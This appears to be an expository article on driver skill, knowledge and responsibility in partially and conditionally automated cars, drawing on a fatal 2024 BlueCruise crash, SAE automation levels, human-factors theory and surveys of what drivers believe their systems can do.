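# Driver skill and knowledge in automated driving, and how systems can be matched to them

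## Control, skill and knowledge in automated driving

In automated driving, hardware and software do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Some cars hold a lane and a speed while the driver watches the road. Others drive themselves within set limits and return control to the driver when they reach them. A few carry passengers with nobody at the wheel while staff in a control room monitor them. In each case, a person still does part of the job. That person's skill and their understanding of the system affect how safe the vehicle is and whether it makes sense to hold them responsible when it hits something.

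### A drive on Interstate 10

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E from San Antonio towards Houston, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He had switched on BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers, controls speed and, on certain mapped highways, lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda CR-V stopped in its lane, and the Honda's driver died. Neither the man nor the car had braked or swerved. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, reconstructs the last half minute before the crash, largely from the car's recordings.

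The road was straight and lit, and a driver looking ahead would have had the Honda in view for about twelve seconds. Another motorist, whose car had no cruise control, had come upon the Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time. The Ford's driver monitoring system tracked the driver's gaze with a camera on the steering column. It alerted him to look back at the road 29 seconds before the impact and again at 8 seconds. In the last five seconds, his eyes went back and forth between the screen and the windshield, and he looked at the road for a total of about a second at most.

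The car behaved roughly as Ford had designed it to. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control, which maintains a set speed and a distance to the vehicle ahead, does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily disrupts surrounding traffic. The separate automatic emergency braking system did not brake either. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to act at night and at such a speed. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph limit.

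This crash probably involved a silent failure, which is researchers' term for an automation error that comes with no warning. The driver remembered no alerts, though the module that would have logged a collision warning saved no data from the crash.

### Who does what at each level

Engineers and regulators describe automated driving systems on a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) quotes the definitions in full. Three jobs can fall to the driver or the system: moving the car, watching the road and reacting to what is there, and stepping in when the system cannot go on (the "fallback").

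| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Driver, when asked |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System, in all conditions | System | System |

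Levels 1 to 4 apply only within an operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather the maker designed the system for. The domain for hands-free BlueCruise includes certain limited-access highways and speeds up to 80 mph.

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system even though it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The large change comes at Level 3, where the car issues a take-over request, a signal to resume driving. The driver then has a time budget, the interval before the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what it can handle. A Level 2 driver may never get such a request and has to notice the trouble unaided. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) also treats crash avoidance as part of the automation itself from Level 3 upward, because the system performs the complete driving task. In the Mach-E it was a separate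 feature, and a driver could switch off emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise.

Heikoop and colleagues point out that the levels are descriptive and technical. The levels record which tasks a design leaves to the person, but don't guarantee that the person does them. On Interstate 10, the system was steering but nobody was watching the road. The levels also don't measure how hard the remaining tasks are, so Heikoop and colleagues counted the skills that each level demands.

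### Knowing how and knowing that

The NTSB ruled out inexperience as a cause of the San Antonio crash. The driver had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and showed that he knew the system when he talked to Ford after the crash. The evidence is indirect because he declined to be interviewed by the investigators. But if the finding is right, he knew that he had to keep his eyes on the road.

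The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic account of how someone can know a thing in this way and still fail to act on it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) attacked what he called the intellectualist view, that acting intelligently means first considering the right propositions and then carrying them out. In his main example, a clever chess player tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. He is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it, and if he does, he may not see how to apply it. Adding maxims about how to apply the first ones does not help, because he would have to apply those too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something cannot be reduced to knowing that certain things are true.

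A driver can have know-that without know-how, or the reverse. One imaginary driver has the know-that: she has studied the manual and the crash report, and knows that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph. But at night on an empty road she still has to notice that a pair of tail lights ahead is growing, judge that the car is standing still, and brake or swerve within a few seconds, and reading has not given her practice in doing so. Another driver has the know-how. After thirty years of driving, he would swerve around the Honda without much thought, but he believes that his car brakes for anything in front of it. He sees the Honda early but waits for his car to slow down, and by the time he reacts it is too late.

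Philosophers still argue over whether Ryle was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes the best-known reply, by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who hold that knowing how to swim is knowing that a particular way of swimming is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that a non-swimmer could learn this at the poolside, from an instructor who points at a swimmer and says "that is a way in which you could swim too". The learner would then know a true proposition about how to swim, but still be unable to swim. Defenders of the view answer that the learner has to grasp the proposition in a special practical way, and critics suspect that grasping it in this way is just know-how.

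Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that matters little for driving, because both sides of the debate accept that telling the learner is not enough. For technology in particular, Norström (2015), in *Knowing how, knowing that, knowing technology*, argues for keeping the two kinds of knowledge separate, partly because Stanley and Williamson's account has great difficulty explaining how people learn technical know-how through training. Ryle also tied the distinction to learning, writing in 1949 that truths "can be imparted" while procedures "can only be inculcated". Drivers can learn a fact from a dashboard message in two seconds, but they need practice to acquire a skill.

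Automation takes some of that practice away. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants, observed that an automatic system leaves its operator to monitor whether it is working properly and to take over (or call someone more experienced) when it is not. Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. She called such results ironies of automation. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes two more. Designers who think of the operator as unreliable make errors of their own, which can be a major source of trouble. And a designer who tries to eliminate the operator leaves that person "to do the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection with little thought given to supporting the operator. Noticing a stationary car at 75 mph is a fair example of such a task.

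### Meaningful human control

The theory that connects a driver's skill with responsibility grew out of a debate about autonomous weapons. In the mid-2010s, campaigners including Article 36 pressed for weapons that select their own targets to remain under "meaningful human control", and many governments adopted the phrase. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observed that the principle was widely accepted, but policymakers and designers still lacked a detailed theory of what it required. They set out to develop one, with self-driving cars as the first civilian application.

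The word "meaningful" excludes some cases that look like control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but has neither the information nor the options to steer what happens. Even someone whose deliberate actions affect the outcome may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based a stronger notion of control on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia, for example, may see that somebody in the street needs his help but be unable to go out, because the process governing his behaviour does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the process to include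 machines as well as minds, and turned the two requirements into conditions for control.

The first is tracking: the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. They borrow a counterfactual test for this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks whether the system's behaviour would have changed to suit if the facts or the reasons had been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very reliably, but did so by relying on the snow in the background. It was tracking the wrong property, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

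The same test applies to the Mach-E's cruise control. It slows for a slower car ahead, but not for a stationary one when the car is travelling at 75 mph, although the driver's reason for avoiding a collision is just as strong. The system instead responded to a different human reason, Ford's wish to avoid braking for bridges. Tracking does not settle which reason should have prevailed, because the theory deliberately leaves open whose reasons count, and people can disagree about that. The condition also applies to driver and car together, so a driver who was looking ahead would have supplied the response that the cruise control lacked.

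The second condition is tracing. Lawyers and philosophers already trace responsibility back to earlier choices. A drunk driver can be responsible for a crash because he chose to drink, even if he was in no state to choose anything when it happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to many people and a machine. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and its possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. For a car, Calvert, Johnsen and George suggest in *Automated Vehicles* that this person could be a passenger, a control-centre employee or, less directly, the vehicle's programmer.

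The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group has both kinds of understanding, which creates a responsibility gap in which something bad happens and it is unclear who should have prevented it or who can fairly answer for it.

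The San Antonio crash is at best a partial example of this. Ford's engineers knew about the 65 mph limit, but the manual did not convey it to the driver, who had the duty to intervene. However, he did not need to know about the limit to know that he should look at the road. The NTSB put his distraction and overreliance first among the causes and listed the system's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor.

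### From tracing to the matching principle

The 2018 wording of the tracing condition requires understanding but does not mention skill. The Delft University of Technology researchers who developed the theory for automated driving added skill in their 2022 synthesis. They interpreted the requirement that someone appreciate the system's capabilities as a requirement that the person have the physical and cognitive capacities their controlling tasks call for. Knowing what BlueCruise can detect is know-that, but supervising it takes practical skill, and a person who cannot supervise it is not in control of the car, however much they have read. Both kinds of knowledge come in degrees, at least when know-that means how much of the system a person understands, so people control a system more meaningfully the more practical skill and theoretical knowledge they have of it.

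The duty on designers follows from the same reading. If what matters is capacity relative to a task, a shortfall can arise because the person can do too little or because the task requires too much. Designers decide what the task requires, so the Delft group concluded that a system should match the technical and psychological capabilities of its users. The 2018 paper had already included a similar guideline, that everyone along the chain should be technically and psychologically capable of their part.

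The argument has two weaknesses. First, "more" sets no threshold, so the principle can be used to rank two drivers but not to judge whether either is good enough. The Delft group did devise a scoring table for tracing, which gives the comparison some numbers. Second, tracing needs only one suitable person somewhere in the chain. In principle, a car whose driver understands nothing could pass if an engineer understood it and accepted the blame. The driver's own competence becomes indispensable when the design gives the driver a job that nobody else can do in time, as it does at Levels 2 and 3.

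Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want researchers to find out when drivers are "in practice able and motivated to do their part". Know-how and know-that cover ability but not motivation. The man in the Mach-E may have lacked a practised habit of looking up, or he may have had the habit and seen no need for it after thousands of uneventful miles, and the crash data are consistent with both explanations.

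The mismatch has two remedies. One is to change the driver through instruction, practice and licensing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for new systems of training and licensing, and Calvert and colleagues liken a refresher course for drivers to a software update. The other is to change the system so that it requires less skill and knowledge or its limits are easier to see. A manufacturer whose sensors work poorly in low light can restrict the automation to daylight, and a road authority can give automated vehicles dedicated lanes.

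The NTSB issued six new recommendations after the San Antonio crash and a second fatal BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia eight days later. They cover data recording, driver monitoring, the links between safety functions, and guidelines for manufacturers. In one, the NTSB asks Ford to make its monitoring add up repeated short distractions, because in the crash cars a forward look of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset the timer. None of the six covers driver training. This is consistent with the NTSB's conclusion about the San Antonio driver, who already knew most of what a lesson on BlueCruise would have taught him.

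## What each level of automation asks of the driver

To match a system to its driver, a designer has to know what the driver must do. The SAE levels describe how the work is divided between person and car, but "watching and reacting" can mean anything from holding a lane without thinking to working out why the car has just steered towards a barrier. Heikoop and colleagues combined the six levels with three types of human behaviour in a grid of eighteen cells, then estimated for each cell how many separate things a driver must be able to do.

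### Skills, rules and reasoning

The three types come from Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, who described them in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), he had earlier designed a control room for a Danish nuclear reactor and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits. He wanted designers to be able to predict what skilled operators do both on ordinary days and in rare emergencies.

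Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention once a person has decided to do something. A driver on a gentle bend makes many small steering corrections and could not explain how she makes them. Most happen too quickly for her to notice an error and then correct it, so she steers by anticipation, using an internal picture of how the car and the road move. Conscious thought can still adjust the whole performance in a general way, as in Rasmussen's example, "Be careful now, the road is slippery."

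In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and follows a stored rule, such as braking when the light turns amber if there is room to stop. The rule may come from an instructor, a manual or past experience, and the person can usually state it. Drivers of Level 2 cars learn new rules, such as putting their hands on the wheel when an icon flashes. Whether a behaviour is rule-based or skill-based can change with training and attention. A learner who recites "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" is following a rule, but ten years later performs the same sequence automatically.

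Drivers rely on knowledge-based behaviour when no rule fits the situation. Suppose a car with lane centring enters roadworks and pulls towards a barrier, and its driver has never seen this before. She has to work out what is happening, decide what she wants (to stay clear of the barrier without entering the next lane), think of ways to do that and predict the result of each. To predict these results, she needs a mental model, a working picture of what the system does and why. This is slow because people can attend to only a few parts of a problem at once, and at 70 mph the car covers about thirty metres every second. In practice she would probably steer back by skill and reason afterwards. Rasmussen stressed that the levels of behaviour interact and are not alternatives.

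He also observed that people take in the same information differently at each level. His example is a flow meter on a control panel, and a tug at the steering wheel from a lane-keeping system is another. As a "signal", the tug is a force that the driver's hands balance without thought. As a "sign", it triggers a rule: the car is drifting, so steer back. As a "symbol", it is evidence that the driver reasons from. If the car is already in the middle of its lane, the tug must have another cause, perhaps an old lane marking that the camera has picked up.

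People find it hard to switch from reading signs to reasoning. Rasmussen quoted testimony to the US Congress by operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a serious accident in 1979. One had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents the designers had anticipated. Another said the crew had still been trying to work out which procedure applied, although nobody had written one for what was happening. The imaginary driver who waits for his car to brake for the Honda makes the same mistake, because he takes the closing gap as a sign that his car will brake, as it usually does.

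Rasmussen's terms conflict with Ryle's. Knowledge-based behaviour is the reasoning people do in an unfamiliar situation when they have no ready rule, which is different from know-that. Rasmussen also used "know-how" for rules that a person can state, which in Ryle's terms is closer to know-that. Knowing the Mach-E's 65 mph limit is know-that, however the driver uses it. One driver may turn it into a rule, and in time a habit, of looking further ahead on fast roads. Another may recall it only when he wonders why the car has not slowed down, and then he has a few seconds to use it in knowledge-based reasoning.

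### How the count works

For the Level 0 baseline, Heikoop and colleagues imagined someone who has just passed a European driving test, because such a driver meets the minimum requirements to drive on the road. They extracted 128 skills from a 2006 document on harmonising driving tests by CIECA, an international association of driving-test authorities. The skills range from checking the oil and tyre pressure, through steering and braking, to merging into traffic. For the rules, they used the 37 relevant articles of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty, where they found 151 main rules and split them into 254. These include a general duty not to endanger others and limits on the size and weight of a load.

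Nobody had compiled a comparable list of knowledge-based behaviours. Advanced driving courses prepare people for unfamiliar situations, so the researchers collected what such courses teach in several European countries. Their list has 65 items, including recognising and correcting a skid, interpreting other drivers' actions and understanding one's own limitations.

They then worked out what automation adds to the demands on the driver and what it removes. Little research existed on this, so they judged what each of eight driver assistance systems on the market takes over. Emergency braking replaces one skill, while adaptive cruise control replaces several. Lane centring relieves the driver of the treaty's rule on position within a lane. For the added demands, they treated the SAE definitions as additional rules and counted the new work of supervision as knowledge-based behaviour. The driver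 has to coordinate with the system, understand who is doing what, and know when it is safe to do something else. For Level 2, they used the most extreme of the Level 1 values.

| Behaviour | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 128 | 127–114 | 114 | 114–43 | 40–0? | 39–0? |
| Rule-based | 254 | 255–250 | 250 | 250–66 | 51–29? | 29–0? |
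| Knowledge-based | 65 | 65–81 | 81 | 81–34? | 0–? | 0? |

The question marks are the researchers' own. The columns add up to 447 items at Level 0 and 445 at Level 2. By this crude count, partial automation hardly shortens the driver's list. It removes fourteen skills and four rules but adds sixteen items of the kind that people handle most slowly.

### The mismatch at Level 3

The Level 3 ranges are wide because they depend on the operational design domain. If a system works only in motorway traffic jams, the driver may still need everything on the Level 2 list. The low figures apply to a system that can drive nearly everywhere. Before setting off, its driver checks the tyres, oil, lights and mirrors, and makes sure the car is registered and properly loaded. Three more rules apply after an accident, which raises the figure of 66 to 69.

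However, the low figures describe the job only while the automation is working. A Level 3 driver is also the fallback, and when the car issues a take-over request, the job reverts to Level 0, which requires 128 skills. At the bottom of the range, 85 of those skills have gone unused since the driver switched the system on. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that expecting this person to perform like someone driving manually "appears to be misplaced".

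Their argument relies on Bainbridge's point that unused skills fade. In Rasmussen's terms, a skill-based task becomes knowledge-based as the skill fades. A driver who used to brake and steer around an obstacle automatically now has to think about how to do it, just when there is least time to think. The driver also has to rebuild a picture of the traffic from nothing, and an abrupt alarm can make this worse. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen proposed that an interface should never force people to a higher level of processing than the task requires. A bare "take over" message breaks that principle if the driver could have dealt with the hazard by skill after seeing it develop, but now has to diagnose it first.

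The case is weaker for a traffic-jam system, whose driver still drives the rest of each trip by hand and so stays in practice. It may also apply at Level 2, one level lower than the table suggests. A Level 2 driver is also a fallback and must have 114 skills available, but uses very few of them during an hour on a motorway with a hands-free system.

Heikoop and colleagues also object to the order in which automation takes over tasks. It starts with speeding up and slowing down, which people do well, and reaches the harder tasks only at the higher levels. They would rather start with what people do badly, such as parallel parking, though they concede that tasks that are hard for drivers tend to be hard to program too. They call for a new set of levels organised around the human. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, more bluntly called the levels used by NHTSA, the US road safety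 regulator, "a liability for autonomous vehicle design and regulation".

### How far to trust the numbers

The individual figures deserve little weight. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that they counted all items equally, so checking the oil counts for as much as an emergency stop, and that they tested nothing on drivers. Many cells rest on inference. An earlier version, *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (Heikoop and Hagenzieker, 2018), describes putting a number on knowledge-based behaviour at Level 3 as "becoming guesswork", while the 2019 paper uses the word "arbitrary" instead. Even the 127 at Level 1 is doubtful, because it seems to come from emergency braking, which acts only for a moment, whereas the SAE definition of Level 1 requires sustained control.

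Much of the knowledge-based row doesn't fit Rasmussen's definition. Its 65 items include dimming the dashboard at night, wearing anti-reflective glasses, getting enough sleep and several techniques for turning a steering wheel. These are facts, habits and motor skills. Training also changes an item's category. A driver who has practised skid recovery on a course has a rule or a skill for it, so the next skid is no longer an unfamiliar situation. The baseline is also somewhat inconsistent, because the imagined driver is a novice but the row comes from advanced courses that most novices have not taken. The row may therefore include much that a new driver might need but doesn't yet have.

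The values in the skill row could only fall as automation increased. The researchers added no skills for driving with assistance systems because basic driving courses did not teach any. The table includes supervision only as something to reason about, but supervisors also need perceptual skills that improve with practice, such as noticing that a car is drifting slightly within its lane or approaching a queue too fast.

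The direction of the changes is more certain. Level 2 clearly adds supervision, and the driver still needs almost all the skills and knowledge that manual driving requires. The argument about Level 3 doesn't depend on whether the right figure is 43 or 60, only on the driver's role as fallback and the premise that people get worse at what they stop doing.

A later analysis, *A new approach for Training Needs Analysis* (2023), started from the automated car instead of the manual driving test. Merriman, Plant and colleagues used hierarchical task analysis, which breaks an overall goal into tasks, sub-tasks and single operations. They found 7 main tasks, 26 sub-tasks and 2,428 operations in one automated vehicle scenario on British roads. They then worked out what knowledge, skills and attitudes a driver needs for these, guided by six themes from the driver training literature, and identified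 over 100 training needs.

Their 2,428 operations and the 447 items in the Delft table are different units, so the totals can't be used to judge which job is harder. The method has the advantage that it can identify skills that exist only because of the automation. It also covers attitudes, which matter when a driver knows what to do but sees no need to do it. However, the results are specific to one system and road, and any other would need a new analysis. The method also lists what drivers need without establishing whether they have it.

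In *What can we learn from Automated Vehicle collisions?* (2021), Merriman, Plant and colleagues had also compared their nine training themes with five real collisions, and they reported that the analysis validated all nine. This support is modest, because five crashes are few and analysts who look for themes chosen in advance are likely to find them. In *Challenges for automated vehicle driver training*, Merriman, Plant and colleagues agree with the Delft researchers on one central point, that drivers of automated vehicles still need manual driving skills.

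### Demand and capability

Traffic psychologists often use the task-capability interface model, which Ray Fuller proposed in 2000, to predict when a driver will lose control, which even a complete list of abilities cannot do. *From Concept to Representation* summarizes the model clearly. Task demand is how hard the situation is at a given moment, considering the road, the other traffic, and the driver's chosen speed and path. Capability is how much of their competence, meaning their general knowledge and skills, the driver is delivering at that moment. Driving feels easy while capability is well above demand and difficult as demand approaches capability. If demand exceeds capability, the driver loses control and may crash.

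The distinction between competence and capability explains how a good driver can fail at an easy task. As far as anyone knows, the Mach-E's driver was competent to steer round the stopped Honda, but he was looking at the screen and using almost none of that competence. Heikoop and colleagues counted competences, so their table cannot show this kind of failure.

Drivers normally adjust the task to keep its demands below their capability. *Task-Difficulty Homeostasis in Car Following Models* cites studies in which drivers doing a second task slowed down or paused a conversation when the driving became demanding. The Dutch road safety research institute SWOV (2010) calls this process calibration and points out that it works only as well as people judge their own state and the risk. One way to measure that judgement is to ask people how many mistakes they expect to make on a test and then give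 them the test.

Automation disturbs both sides of calibration, demand and capability. While the system is working, demand feels very low, so the driver has no reason to slow down or put his phone away, and his capability gradually falls to match. At a take-over request or a silent failure, demand suddenly rises to the full difficulty of a situation he did not choose, at a speed the car was maintaining. In manual driving he could have eased off the accelerator half a minute earlier, but in an automated car he can do that only if he has been watching closely enough to notice the problem developing.

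The model has become a common way to organise research on take-overs. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, sorts everything that affects take-over time into demand and capability. Demand covers the road infrastructure, the driving context, environmental conditions and the features of the automation itself, so designers can help keep it below the driver's capability. Training raises competence, but a longer time budget or a lower speed reduces demand and, unlike training, still works when the driver is tired.

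### The unsafe valley

If the driver's capability falls as the automation improves, a better system may not make the car safer. Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility and other potentially useful human factors concepts*, treated assistance and automation as parts of one continuous scale. In 2017, Flemisch and others suggested that safety may dip in the middle of that scale, and called the dip an "unsafe valley". The name plays on the "uncanny valley" of robotics, where a robot that looks almost human unsettles people more than one that looks like a machine. At the assistance end, the driver is busy and alert, and at the fully automated end, the car doesn't need a driver. In between, the car drives well enough for the driver to stop paying attention, but it still needs the driver.

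Don Norman, who writes about the design of everyday technology, made much the same point in 1990, arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there". Supervisors expect the system to do its job, and for hundreds or thousands of hours it does. When it fails, they have to re-engage, diagnose the problem and decide what to do, which is knowledge-based behaviour under the worst conditions for it.

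Some invented numbers show how the valley could arise. A hazard causes a crash only if both the system and the driver miss it. Suppose a basic system misses one hazard in 10, and its alert driver misses one in 20 of those, so together they miss one in 200. A much better system misses only one in 100, but its driver has relaxed and misses half of those. Together they also miss one in 200, so the tenfold improvement in the system has not made the car safer. If the relaxed driver instead misses four in five, together they miss one in 125, and the car is more dangerous than the one with the basic system. The valley ends when the system is so good that safety no longer depends on the driver. A system that misses only one hazard in 1,000 is safer than any of these combinations, even if its driver is asleep.

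Flemisch and his co-authors offered their valley as a first sketch, and it occurs in a real car only if drivers' attention declines faster than the system's errors do. Designers can prevent as many crashes by halving the share of failures that drivers miss as by halving the number of failures, provided that drivers have time to act on what they notice.

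## What drivers believe their systems can do

Some drivers miss a hazard because they are looking elsewhere, while others see it in good time but expect the car to deal with it. What they expect depends on their mental model of the system, and most owners' models have large gaps. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,466 US drivers in August and September 2025 for *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They asked drivers to mark 28 statements as true or false, 16 about adaptive cruise control and 12 about lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. One false statement was that adaptive cruise control brakes with full force when a frontal crash is imminent, and one true statement was that sun glare can affect lane centring.

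People who had bought their car in the previous five years judged about 65% of the cruise control statements correctly and 67% of the lane centring ones. Random guessing would give 50%. If an owner knows some answers and guesses the rest, a score of 65% means she knows only about 30%. The real pattern is probably more complicated, because someone with a firm false belief does worse than someone who guesses.

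Mason and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer, and confidence only weakly predicted knowledge. Confidence was above the median for 41% of people who scored below the median and 59% of those who scored above it. New-car buyers rated their understanding of cruise control higher than used-car buyers did, but scored no better. The respondents were paid volunteers from an online platform and included too few older people and people without a college education to represent all US drivers.

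### Where the beliefs come from

A driver's mental model affects how much they trust the system. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) describes trust as an attitude towards something that helps a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust grows with use, because a driver who expects the car to handle a situation and then sees it do so relies on it more the next time. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

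People usually learn a system's name before they use it. Teoh (2020), for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems by name alone. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other names, including Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems that allowed hands-free driving. Most of these people didn't own the cars, so the figures describe first impressions that use may later correct.

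The evidence on advertising is weaker. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026), a Reuters report from July, describes a survey of over 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries. Two-thirds believed advertising overstates what these systems can do, and 30% named misunderstanding or misuse as the leading cause of safety problems. The brake maker Brembo paid for the survey, which collected professional opinion and did not measure what drivers believe or how advertisements change their beliefs. In Mason and colleagues' survey, only 3% to 4% of buyers said advertisements had influenced their decision to buy a car with adaptive cruise control, though people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

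Sellers say little about limits. Among buyers of new cars with adaptive cruise control, 66% remembered the seller mentioning it and 34% remembered hearing how to switch it on and off, but only 12% remembered hearing when it might not work as expected. Among buyers of used cars, 6% remembered hearing about these limits. Some of these conversations had taken place five years earlier, so buyers may have forgotten part of what they heard. About half of the buyers who had an owner's manual had read about cruise control in it. Even careful readers can't learn about a limit from the manual if the manufacturer omits it, as Ford did with the 65 mph limit.

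Most owners who tried to learn about their systems did so by driving with them, and they said this taught them the most.

### How well use corrects a false belief

In a simulator experiment, Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, tested what happens when drivers start with the wrong idea of a system. They chose 51 participants from 396 applicants, matched them into three groups and gave each group a different description of the same system. A realistic description listed all the potential failures, an idealised one mentioned none, and an incorrect one warned of problems the system did not have. All participants then drove with the same system three times within six weeks.

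As drivers used the system, all three groups replaced their false beliefs with a more realistic picture of it. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato's thesis, reports that the more mental effort people needed to revise their model, the less they trusted and accepted the system. The idealised description raised trust at first, but trust fell steadily as drivers met limits it had left out. The thesis concludes that trial and error, without accompanying information, is not enough to build stable trust.

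Problems that participants had read about but never met also tended to drop out of their mental models. This improved the models of the group given the wrong description, because those problems did not exist. But a real limit that a driver rarely meets would presumably fade in the same way, and the most dangerous failures are rare. Beggiato and Krems could make the system's limits appear within three drives, while an owner may go years without approaching a stationary car at 75 mph with nothing else in front.

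Surveys of owners also suggest that drivers learn slowly from using their systems. Mason and colleagues cite work by DeGuzman and Donmez (2021), in which owners of cars with adaptive cruise control answered 52% of questions about it correctly and non-owners 47%. Owners knew hardly more about its limitations than non-owners. The Record-Herald, a local newspaper, reported on an AAA study in which drivers learned from regular use but never understood the system as well as a group that had received short, extensive instruction. Some became highly confident without understanding the system.

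The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers increasingly preferred Level 2 systems, trusted them more and thought them safer. It draws on an annual survey designed to represent the US population. In the survey by Mason and colleagues, 79% of buyers agreed that they could trust adaptive cruise control. The buyers' test scores suggest that this trust comes more from driving without incident than from knowing how the system works. Such trust may be justified in ordinary traffic but still mislead drivers about rare situations.

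### Capabilities, limits and duties

A driver can be wrong about what the system does, where it stops working, or what the driver still has to do. These mistakes have different consequences, and correcting one does not correct the others.

The most basic mistake is not knowing that the car has the system. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of cars from 2021 or later that came with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard. They checked the answers against a catalogue of models and trims. Of the owners, 17.1% said that their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4% said that it had no lane keeping assistance. Yet 77.5% were "very" or "fully" confident in their answer about lane keeping, slightly more than for cruise control. Accuracy about lane keeping rose from about 61% among owners of 2021 cars to over 90% among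 owners of 2025 cars.

The reasons owners gave for their answers suggest how some had gone wrong. Owners who were confident and right had typically used the system, and many had heard about it from a dealer. Owners who were confident and wrong gave these reasons less often. Those who gave the right answer but doubted it were more likely to complain of confusing names. Every car in the sample had both systems, so the study could find owners who didn't know about a function their car had, but not owners who believed in one it lacked. The second error is more dangerous, because a driver who doesn't know about lane keeping may be startled by a tug at the wheel but is still steering.

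Drivers' false beliefs about system limits are harder to correct because they are nearly true. The Record-Herald lists several from the AAA study, including that adaptive cruise control reacts to stationary objects in the lane, such as construction cones, and that it works in all weather. A driver who believes "my car brakes for what is in front of it" will see little in a normal week to contradict that, because the exceptions depend on speed, light or the kind of obstacle.

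Drivers can be mistaken about which tasks the system handles and which remain theirs. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of Tesla Autopilot's and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist's were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. All three are Level 2 systems. Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022) gives the sample as 600 active users. The differences between brands can't be attributed to the systems' names, because Super Cruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and different people buy Cadillacs, Teslas and Nissans.

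Streetsblog USA's *Most Drivers Don't Know the Difference Between AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021) describes an earlier quiz by MIT and the market research firm J.D. Power, which found that most of 4,000 owners thought driver assistance made a car "fully automated self driving". That result shows confusion about a term, but drivers may watch the road or look at a phone whether or not they know the right word.

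### What Tesla drivers take as evidence

Interviews, unlike true-or-false questions, can show how people reason from the car's behaviour to trust. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, a Level 2 system despite its name. They searched the transcripts for passages in which a driver mentioned both a manoeuvre, such as braking, and a feeling of safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which they called tracking. Their use of the term covers only the driver's immediate reasons, not the moral reasons that the full theory also includes.

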